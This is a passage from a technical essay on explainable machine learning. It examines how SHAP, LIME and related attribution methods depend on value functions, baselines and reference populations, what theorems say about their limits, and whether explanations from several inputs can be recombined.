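The observational function is also hard to estimate. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the known values, but with continuous features the explained case may be the only match. Every non-empty set of features then has the worth $f(x)$, and each of the $M$ features gets the same attribution, $(f(x) - \phi_0)/M$, regardless of how the model uses it. Practical methods therefore model the relationships between the features or train a surrogate.

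The case for (0.25, 0.25) begins with the fact that interventional values depend on inputs that never occur. Computing them requires running the model on (1,0) and (0,1), where the training data did nothing to determine its output. Suppose we add 10 to the output at (1,0) and change nothing else. The model still returns $x_1$ for every case that can occur, but its interventional SHAP values at (1,1) are now 3 and −2.5. The observational values are still 0.25 each. The models that hide discrimination in Rawal and colleagues' tests exploit the same dependence on inputs that never occur.

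Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability theory. A model usually estimates the expected outcome given all the features. If we want its output for a subset to be the same kind of estimate, the laws of probability require us to average over the missing features given the known ones. The interventional function breaks this rule in the example, because it gives 0.5 when we know that $x_2 = 1$, even though this and the relationship between the features imply that the output is 1.

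This argument is valid, but it assumes that the explanation should describe what we can learn about the outcome from the features. Someone who wants to know how the function responds to its inputs has no reason to accept that assumption. For them, the values 3 and −2.5 correctly reflect a jump in the altered model, even if no real case reaches it.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticise both the observational and the interventional value functions. The observational function credits features the model doesn't use and splits credit among redundant ones, while the interventional function relies on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They argue that repairs complicate the method, for instance by requiring causal assumptions about the features, and that Shapley values don't suit what people want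 from explanations in any case.

Their criticism rules out a single answer for all purposes, but there is often an answer for a particular purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends interventional values for a loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to. It recommends observational values for a biologist who uses a model to learn which genes are related to a disease. Covert and colleagues suggest that observational values may also help detect bias, since they can credit a protected attribute when the model uses something closely related to it. But the credit alone does not show whether the model uses the attribute itself.

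### Compared with what?

Interventional values depend on a further choice, the cases that supply the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi propose using a single baseline input. Their method, Baseline Shapley, is the combination of zeros and Shapley values from the toy example, except that the baseline can be any input. The prediction at (1,1) then has four possible explanations:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ at (1,1) |
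|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 2, 2 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0, 4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 4, 0 |
| (1,1) | 4 | 0, 0 |

These attributions average 1.5 for each feature, which is the SHAP value. The two match because the interventional value function is an average over baselines, and the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. So a SHAP value of 1.5 combines comparisons in which the feature contributes nothing with others in which it accounts for the whole prediction.

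A baseline makes the comparison explicit, but someone has to choose it, and a feature that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of 0. For the digit images, the baseline is zero, which stands for a blank pixel, so a blank region gets no attribution even if it distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

### A local reference population

SHAP usually compares a case with the whole dataset, so it can describe how the case differs from the average case without showing how the model behaves near that case. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 at $x_1 = 0$. On either side of the jump, SHAP and LIME give $x_1$ an attribution that does not depend on how far away the jump is.

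Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the Shapley formula and gives more weight to reference cases that are close to the explained input. If $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$ are the reference cases, the value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f\bigl(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\Bigl(-D\bigl(x_{\bar S}, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2/\sigma^2\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is a distance computed from the missing features only. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary interventional SHAP values. As $\sigma$ shrinks, all attributions approach zero, because the explained input ends up being compared with copies of itself. The attributions still add up exactly, but to the difference between the prediction and the local average.

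If each changed feature multiplies a case's weight by 1/4 in the toy model, the base value at (1,1) rises from 1 to 2.56 and both attributions fall from 1.5 to 0.72. At (1,0), the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ change from 0.5 and −1.5 to 0.08 and −0.72. The attribution of $x_1$ thus shrinks from a third of the size of $x_2$'s to a ninth, and the ratio would approach zero if the neighbourhood narrowed further. Changing $x_1$ alone has no effect at (1,0), so Neighbourhood SHAP moves towards what Amoukou and Brunel want.

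Changing the reference population can reverse the sign of an attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of how many bicycles would be rented on a hot day. SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow neighbourhood gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 in the whole dataset but −0.08 among days with almost the same temperature. They found a similar reversal for house prices in Boston, where the share of low-status residents correlated with price at −0.76 overall and 0.15 among similar areas.

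These local correlations are weak, especially the −0.08, and they describe the data rather than the model, so they make the reversals plausible but do not confirm them. Even if the reversals are right, they do not make the ordinary SHAP values wrong, because a hot day can have more rentals than an average day but fewer than a slightly cooler day.

A local reference also reduces the number of unrealistic inputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real cases from the artificial ones that SHAP creates, and the classifiers did markedly worse when the neighbourhood was small. The researchers also explained a model that hides its discrimination, which predicts reoffending from race alone when the inputs are realistic. For ten people, this concealment affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than Kernel SHAP.

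The main difficulty is choosing $\sigma$. A narrow neighbourhood may contain few cases, which makes the estimates noisy, and distances are less informative when there are many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions for a range of values of $\sigma$. This requires no further runs of the model, because only the weights change.

They also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP values of nearby inputs instead of changing the reference. For a 42-year-old in the census data, age had a positive SHAP value and education a negative one, but averaging over similar people reversed both signs. The average is more stable by design, but the wider the range of inputs it covers, the less it reflects how the model behaves at the explained input.

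### How much of the disagreement do these choices explain?

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Sarpong and Commey cite this study for a median rank correlation below 0.5 among six methods.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) repeated the comparison for neural networks on the COMPAS reoffending data and also found that methods often ranked the features differently. But when they compared the attributions for a single feature across people, those from most methods were highly correlated, except for methods that report plain gradients. They conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from how the methods measure effects, including the baseline they use, and not from differences in quality.

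Two features in their simulated data show how both findings can be true. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and normally distributed with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The contributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$ when measured from zero, and $x_1$ and $x_2 - 2$ when measured from the average. For each feature, the two sets of attributions differ only by a constant, so their correlation across cases is exactly 1. Yet the feature with the larger attribution differs between the two sets in 49% of cases. Both explanations are exact, and the model has no interactions.

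Different baselines are therefore enough to make methods disagree a great deal, though real disagreements can have other causes. LIME and Kernel SHAP add sampling noise, and methods differ in how they divide interactions among features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to the neighbourhood and loss that each method uses.

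Matching the methods' choices and measuring the disagreement that remains can help separate its causes. Koenen and Wright compared integrated gradients and gradient × input in this way on their simulated data. With a baseline of zero, the two methods gave similar attributions. When they changed the baseline of integrated gradients to the average, three of the four features got clearly different attributions. The census experiment, in which several removal rules gave nearly the same result, also suggests that methods agree when their choices are close. Both comparisons support Koenen and Wright's conclusion, but neither shows how much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found would disappear if the choices were matched.

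### Reporting the choices

Covert and colleagues' framework leaves out methods that use gradients or pass contributions backwards through a neural network. Sarpong and Commey cover these too, in a taxonomy published in July 2026. They organise the methods around five choices, not all of which apply to every method:

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
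| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which neighbourhood counts as local? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backwards through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

Their central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Correctly computed attributions for a prediction of 4 varied between 0 and 4, which makes the claim hard to dispute. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions along with the attributions.

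The summary is not listed separately among the five choices, although changing it alone can change an attribution from 1.5 to 2 in the toy model. The method's name usually identifies the summary. Fully described, the 1.5 is an interventional Shapley value of the model's output, with all four inputs weighted equally as the reference. This description lets a reader reproduce the number and see that a 2 from LIME does not contradict it.

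Besides the value function and reference, a study needs to report the number of samples and how much the attributions vary between runs. The value function and reference alone do not show whether the computation was accurate, because Kernel SHAP with 200 samples and an exact calculation can have the same ones.

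## What does one explanation tell about the model on other inputs?

The toy model $f = 4x_1x_2$ and the linear model $g = -2 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$ have the same explanation at (1,1). Both output 4 there, with a base value of 1 and a SHAP value of 1.5 for each feature. But at (0,0) the toy model outputs 0 and the linear model outputs −2.

Infinitely many other models share this explanation. For any number $t$, a function that outputs 4 at (1,1), $t$ at both (1,0) and (0,1), and $-2t$ at (0,0) has a mean output of 1 and SHAP values at (1,1) of 1.5 for both features.

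| $t$ | Output at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) and (0,1) | Output at (0,0) | Effect of changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (toy model) | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 (linear model) | 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | −20 | +6 |

A positive attribution for $x_1 = 1$ suggests that the output would be lower if $x_1$ were 0. This is true of the first two models. In the third, the output would stay the same, and in the fourth it would rise.

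### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete (another name for locally accurate) and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties. Observational SHAP values are not linear in this sense when features depend on each other, since they can credit a feature that the model ignores. When features are independent, they equal the interventional values, so using them does not always avoid the result.

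The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds if feature $j$ of the input $x$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them from the attributions alone. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference data lie outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$.
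- The set of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the behaviour inside the interval, the set must contain models that continue it outside with a few linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The binary toy example therefore only illustrates the theorem, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values.

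Call the first behaviour the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps it, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it when the second behaviour is the true one. Both are worst cases over all models with the behaviour in question. Then for any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models that the user cannot tell apart:

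1. Take models that depend on feature $j$ only. Linearity and completeness then give every other feature an attribution of zero.
2. By completeness, the attribution of feature $j$ is the output at $x$ minus the mean output.
3. Fix the behaviour inside the interval and raise or lower the outputs outside it. This changes the mean, so the attribution can take any value.
4. Do this once for the rising behaviour and once for the falling one, with the same target attribution.

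Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval and the average applicant 40%. Income's attribution is 20 points whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chance. Knowing the prediction and the base value does not show which way the chance would move, because two models that differ in this way can have the same values for both.

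Han and colleagues proved that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, which may be far from the explained input. Here the explanation fails around the input itself, however small $\delta$ is, because completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's outputs elsewhere.

In general, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, though people often draw both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, where Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

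### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem does not establish how often the inferences fail for models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this question with a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases if the mean of $X^n$ over the reference data is between 1/2 and 1.

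This condition is not sufficient by itself, because the error rate depends heavily on the reference data the input is compared with. For $n = 2$, the signs differ in 29% to 31% of cases when the reference data has a mean of zero, as claimed, but in only about 1% when every reference case has the value 0.9.

For each of five tabular and three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's response. The first task was to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature gave the higher output. The second was to identify features that changed the output unusually strongly when moved.

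SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The LIME in this comparison added Gaussian noise to the features, so its success is only weak evidence about the default tabular version, which groups feature values into four bins.

The first task is a harsh test of SHAP because the decision rule used only whether the attribution exceeded a threshold. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value for income. With symmetrically distributed features, the rule would do no better than chance on such a model, although dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean would recover the slope exactly. The experiment shows that a common way of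 reading SHAP values fails, but another way might have done better. The second task used the size of the attribution and is less open to this objection. Both tasks involve small changes to one feature, which favours methods that measure the effect of such changes.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. A single run can show whether a salary €5,000 higher would change a loan decision. At (1,1) in the toy model, one run with $x_1 = 0$ distinguishes all four models in the table.

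Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and we want to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a range of length $\delta$. A change that reaches $\varepsilon$ and disappears again inside the range must occupy a stretch of at least $2\varepsilon/L$. A randomly placed query hits that stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ queries detect the change with probability

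$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n,$$

and they never report a change where there is none. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance, and five queries find the change 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. With ten features, the chance of success per query is about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' figure of roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. They offer the procedure as a method with a guarantee, and expect that others can find methods that need fewer queries for particular questions.

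A bank's developers can query its model directly, so they have little reason to infer its outputs on other inputs from SHAP values. An applicant usually has only the decision and the explanation.

### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

An explanation that fails to answer one question may still convey something else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be at all. They start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the recipient considers possible. The functions in $\mathcal{F}$ that match the model's prediction at $x_0$ form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and those that also match the explanation form a subset of it, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is strictly less complex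 than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

Their measure of complexity comes from the theory of machine learning. The Rademacher complexity of a class is its ability to match random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\biggl[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\biggr].$$

One draws $n$ inputs, gives each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many repetitions. If a class can match any labels, knowing that the model belongs to it gives no information about the model's outputs on those inputs.

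In the toy example, suppose we know only that the outputs lie between −8 and 8 and that the output at (1,1) is 4. For every set of labels on a sample of the other three inputs, some function matches perfectly, so the best agreement is always 8. After we learn the SHAP values, only the functions with outputs $t$, $t$ and $-2t$ on these inputs remain. For the labels +1, +1, +1 the best agreement is now 0, because the three outputs sum to zero. Averaged over all eight sets of labels, the best agreement falls from 8 to 8/3, so the explanation is informative here even though it doesn't determine $t$.

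An explanation that only repeats the prediction is never informative, because it leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ as it was. For the other methods, the result depends on the class:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with bounded outputs; bounded polynomials of any degree | Linear functions with bounded coefficients; functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
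| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, each using one feature | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchors | Rules with exceptions, on trees of any depth | Rules without exceptions, on trees of any depth |

To prove this for gradients, we can start with any differentiable function that matches the random labels as well as possible. In a tiny region around $x_0$ that contains none of the sampled inputs, we can bend the function until its gradient at $x_0$ equals the given one, without changing how well it matches the labels. The same argument works for functions that stay close to a straight line but have small, steep ripples, so a model can be simple on a large scale and still have uninformative gradients. The gradient must change slowly, not just be limited in size, to apply beyond the point where it was computed.

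SHAP also fails, which is less obvious because SHAP values average over the whole dataset. The interventional values at $x_0$ depend only on the mean output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf, match every label, and use the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values.

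The result for sums of single-feature trees is more surprising, because SHAP recovers the contributions in additive models exactly. But each contribution is only the height of that feature's curve at one point, relative to the curve's average, so the rest of the curve remains unknown.

A shallow tree has too few leaves for this construction. The SHAP values and the prediction determine the tree's mean output, and a tree that uses all its leaves to match the sample may be unable to have that mean. The proof uses samples of at least $2^K$ inputs for trees of depth $K$, or more than a million at depth 20. An explanation can therefore count as "informative" while providing very little information in practice, and Günther and colleagues say that measuring the amount of information is the obvious next step.

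Their claim that one cannot deduce any tangible information from an explanation of a complex model also needs a careful reading, because the SHAP values and the prediction together always reveal the model's mean output, such as a bank's average approval rate. The mean counts as uninformative because a deep tree can have any given mean and still match any finite sample. The recipient lacks information about the model's outputs for other individual cases.

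### Vouching for stability

If restricting the class of models is unrealistic, a provider could instead add information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose stating a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ such that, for any two inputs within distance $r$ of $x_0$, the explanations differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that gradient explanations with this guarantee are informative for the class of all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, whereas gradients alone are not informative for this class.

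For example, suppose a model's predicted house price rises by €3,000 per extra square metre at 100 m², and the provider guarantees that this slope changes by at most €20 per square metre between 70 and 130 m². Going from 100 to 110 m² must then add between €29,000 and €31,000 to the predicted price. Without the guarantee, the €3,000 figure describes the slope only at 100 m².

The explanation here is an exact gradient, so its stability is a property of the model, whereas other explainers can be stable and still wrong. A recipient cannot verify the guarantee from one explanation and has to trust whoever gives it. Günther and colleagues have not proved a corresponding result for SHAP.

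A stability guarantee cannot hold everywhere. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved in 2022 that attributions which change continuously with the input can give the wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right advice switches. A provider would have to exclude these regions from the guarantee or report a high rate of change there.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions of high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation algorithms are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and they name the AI Act specifically. To be suitable, the explanations would have to come with more information, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable.

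In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already combined legal, philosophical and technical arguments against using such algorithms to meet legal duties to explain. They were concerned with providers whose interests conflict with the recipient's. The newer results also apply to honest providers and to explanations computed without error.

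Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of one decision must also restrict what the model does on other inputs, because all the common algorithms probe the model on other inputs to produce the explanation. They add that nobody can judge an algorithm's quality by looking at each explanation in isolation. They are answering the objection that a right to an explanation concerns one decision, since a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused this loan and doesn't need to reconstruct the bank's model.

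I find this reply only partly convincing. It justifies their way of evaluating algorithms, but a statement about one decision, such as "Your income lowered your score by 20 points compared with the average applicant", can be true and useful without predicting other decisions. This defence of single-decision explanations fails, however, when the applicant wants to use the explanation to contest the decision or to do better next time. Both require knowing what the model would have done with a different income, and an applicant will naturally take the statement to imply that.

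Real models may be simpler than the worst cases in the proofs. Günther and colleagues themselves cite image classifiers that are accurate despite having low curvature. But using this to defend an explanation requires showing that the model in question belongs to a simple class, which is the additional information Günther and colleagues ask for. A follow-up by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, adds that explanations often don't mean what people expect, so interpreting them correctly takes expert knowledge.

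### How far does a surrogate reach?

A local surrogate is supposed to hold for a region of inputs, so the recipient needs to know which region. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call the region's size coverage and describe a three-way trade-off between coverage, fidelity and complexity. A simple surrogate can be faithful in a small region, but extending the region requires larger errors or a more complicated surrogate.

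In the toy model, feature ablation is exact but covers only three of the four inputs, while LIME covers all four with an error of 1 at each. Adding a product term to LIME's surrogate removes the error, but the surrogate then no longer gives one number per feature.

Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents and explained one input with surrogates fitted in four balls of different sizes, using 2,000 random points in each. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest ball and negative in the three smaller ones. Fidelity improved as the ball shrank, and fidelity and the coefficients had almost stopped changing at the two smallest sizes.

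They then fitted 500 surrogates per radius, each to a new sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, average fidelity tended to fall and one coefficient gradually changed from negative to positive. Near the radius where that coefficient crosses zero, its sign depends on which points are sampled. On a diabetes dataset, surrogates for smaller regions could generally be more accurate and use fewer features.

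These experiments are small and mostly use artificial data, but they show why a coefficient is hard to use without knowing what region it describes. A positive and a negative coefficient were both correct summaries of the same model around the same input. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest showing the user a range of radii instead of picking one.

An Anchors rule defines the region of inputs it covers, whereas a list of LIME coefficients or SHAP values does not show which inputs it covers. A rule without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth because it determines the label for a whole set of inputs that actually occur. Amoukou and Brunel also attach explanations to regions, but their numbers are average losses, not predicted outputs.

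### Checking explanations from outside

People who receive explanations could pool them and compare each one with the decisions about others. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a company that screens job applications and wants its explanations to look fair. Applicants, or an organisation acting for them, have only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases. From these, they want to estimate the share of bad explanations, which are those whose simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction of the inputs in the explanation's region.

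The number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is again the share of inputs in the smallest region. Suppose $\lambda$ is one in a billion and the auditor wants the estimate to be accurate to within about one percentage point. The constants in the proof then imply that, for any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer for which an estimate from 73,000 cases misses this accuracy with a probability of at least one third. Regions this small can arise with just 20 features, as in the example of the three spheres.

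The bound depends on the smallest region, so it may be too pessimistic for some explainers. If only a handful of inputs have tiny regions, an auditor can ignore them with little effect on the estimated share. The auditor can't do this when tiny regions are typical, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect for images.

SHAP values don't come with a region, so this kind of audit doesn't apply to them. Recipients could still check that every prediction minus the sum of its attributions gives the same base value. This would catch careless mistakes, but a company could pass the check by dividing the correct total among the features however it liked.

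Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users can never collectively guarantee that explanations of complex, high-dimensional models are trustworthy, and that checking them requires a third-party auditor with more access to the model. If the auditor can draw realistic inputs from an explanation's region, about 400 runs of the model are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the explanation disagrees with the model, however small the region is. Producing realistic inputs is the difficult part. They are needed because a model built to hide discrimination can behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real applicants.

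## Can contributions from several explanations be added up to predict a new input?

A single explanation leaves the model's outputs on other inputs almost entirely open, but a bank that explains every decision soon has thousands of explanations. A new applicant may have the income of one earlier applicant and the age of another. One could take the contribution of income from the first explanation and that of age from the second, do the same for every other feature, and add everything to the base value:

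$$\hat f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j\bigl(x^{(j)}\bigr), \qquad x^{(j)}_j = x_j.$$

The donor for feature $j$ is an input $x^{(j)}$ that matches the new input $x$ in that feature and may differ from it in all the others. The recombination test compares the sum $\hat f(x)$ with the model's actual output $f(x)$.

In the toy model, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 at (1,0) and $x_2$ contributes 0.5 at (0,1). Adding these to the base value of 1 predicts 2 at (1,1), where the model outputs 4. Another method is to average the contributions for each feature value. The contribution of $x_1 = 1$ is 1.5 at (1,1) and 0.5 at (1,0), which averages to 1. The average for $x_2 = 1$ is also 1, so this method predicts 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

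| New input | Model output | Sum with contributions from other inputs | Sum with averaged contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |

All of these errors come from the interaction of +1 or −1, which SHAP splits equally between the two features. A donor that shares only one feature value with the new input always has the opposite interaction. At (1,1), the two donors contribute −0.5 each, or −1 in total, where the model has +1, so the sum is too low by 2. Averaging cancels the interaction, which leaves an error of 1. The averaged predictions match those of LIME's surrogate with equal weights.

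### When does the sum match the model?

Suppose the test succeeds for every new input, whichever donors we use. Replacing one donor for feature $j$ with another then leaves the sum unchanged, so both donors must give feature $j$ the same contribution. Each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, and we can write it as $h_j(x_j)$. Local accuracy then says that

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j(x_j),$$

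which is an additive model. A model with an interaction therefore fails the test for at least some donors, whatever the value function.

The converse holds for interventional SHAP values. Let $f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. When we learn feature $j$, the term $f_j$ changes from its average to its actual value and no other term changes. This is true whatever we knew before, so

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

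The formula uses only the average of each term by itself, so it holds even if the features depend on each other.

Observational SHAP values can fail the test even on an additive model. One example is $f = x_1$ with two binary features that are equal in 80% of cases, each being 0 or 1 equally often. Knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output, although the model ignores $x_2$. The SHAP value of $x_1 = 1$ is 0.35 at (1,1) but 0.65 at (1,0), while the SHAP value of $x_2 = 1$ is 0.15 at both (1,1) and (0,1). Adding the 0.65 from (1,0) and the 0.15 from (0,1) to the average output of 0.5 gives a prediction of 1.3 for (1,1), but the model outputs 1.

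Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved a general version of these results in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. To check whether Kernel SHAP's approximations preserve the property, they also trained a generalised additive model on a travel dataset and computed Kernel SHAP values for many cases. For the feature they show, the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which has abrupt steps.

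### Interactions as separate contributions

The toy model splits into a mean, two separate effects and an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg show that every value function produces a split of this kind for every model. They call it the Shapley-GAM, after generalised additive models. It has one component for each set $S$ of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

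The component of a single feature is what it adds when nothing else is known, $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The component of a pair is what the two features jointly add beyond their separate effects, $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$. For the toy model at (1,1), these components are 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

A Shapley value gives each feature an equal share of every component it belongs to:

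$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

A feature's contribution changes from one input to the next because it includes shares of interactions with other features. Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's value for many inputs often gives points scattered around a curve. For interventional SHAP values, the vertical scatter comes from interactions, apart from computation errors. The scatter shows how much of the SHAP values comes from interactions, which a single value doesn't reveal.

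How much of a model counts as interaction depends on the value function. If we replace missing features of the toy model with zeros, the value function at (1,1) is 0 for every set of features except the full one, where it is 4. The mean and the separate effects vanish, and the whole model is one interaction, $4x_1x_2$. Both features get 0 at (1,0) and at (0,1), so the recombined prediction for (1,1) is 0.

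One way to pass the test with such a model is to report interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which assign a number to every set of at most $n$ features. With $n = 1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with $n = M$ they are the components of the Shapley-GAM. For values of $n$ in between, the numbers also include contributions from interactions among more than $n$ features. With $n = 2$, for example, a three-way interaction worth 6 adds 3 to each of its three pairs and subtracts 1 from each of its three features, so the total is still 6.

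If no interaction in the model involves more than $n$ features, each interventional $n$-Shapley value depends only on the features in its own set. Contributions from different explanations then add up exactly, as long as each one comes from an input that matches the new input on every feature in the set. This condition gets harder to meet as $n$ grows. In the toy model, only the input (1,1) can supply the contribution for the pair (1,1). The explanation also gets longer, since 20 features have 190 pairs.

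Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern, a function that consists of a single interaction among $k$ features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for the value function. They could estimate the interaction precisely for $k = 3$. For $k = 7$ they could detect it, but estimating it precisely would have required too many samples to be practical. With too few samples, the estimates contained spurious interactions among fewer features.

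Some models rely on interactions much more than others trained on the same data. To measure this, Bordt and von Luxburg computed the average size of the sets in the Shapley-GAM, weighted by the size of their components, for four types of classifier on four datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the most similar known cases, relied very heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. A bank could therefore sometimes choose a model whose explanations combine well to predict new inputs, and lose little accuracy.

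### What does averaging achieve?

Averaging the contributions at each feature value produces an additive model, with one curve per feature. Partial dependence is another common way to get such curves. It sets a feature to a given value in every case of the data and averages the model's outputs. Subtracting each curve's mean before adding the curves keeps the sum from counting the average output once per feature. A third common way is to fit the additive model closest to $f$ in mean squared error.

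With independent features and interventional SHAP values, all three give the same curves. Every interaction component averages to zero if we vary one of its features and hold the others fixed. Averaging $\phi_j$ over all cases with the same $x_j$ therefore removes its shares of the interactions and leaves $f_j(x_j) = v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)$, which is the centred partial dependence. These curves also give the best additive fit, because the interactions they leave out are uncorrelated with every function of a single feature.

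We can also calculate how much accuracy is lost without averaging. Suppose an interaction among $s$ features has variance $\sigma^2$, and we draw $K$ random donors for each feature and average their contributions. The interaction adds

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{Ks}\Bigr)$$

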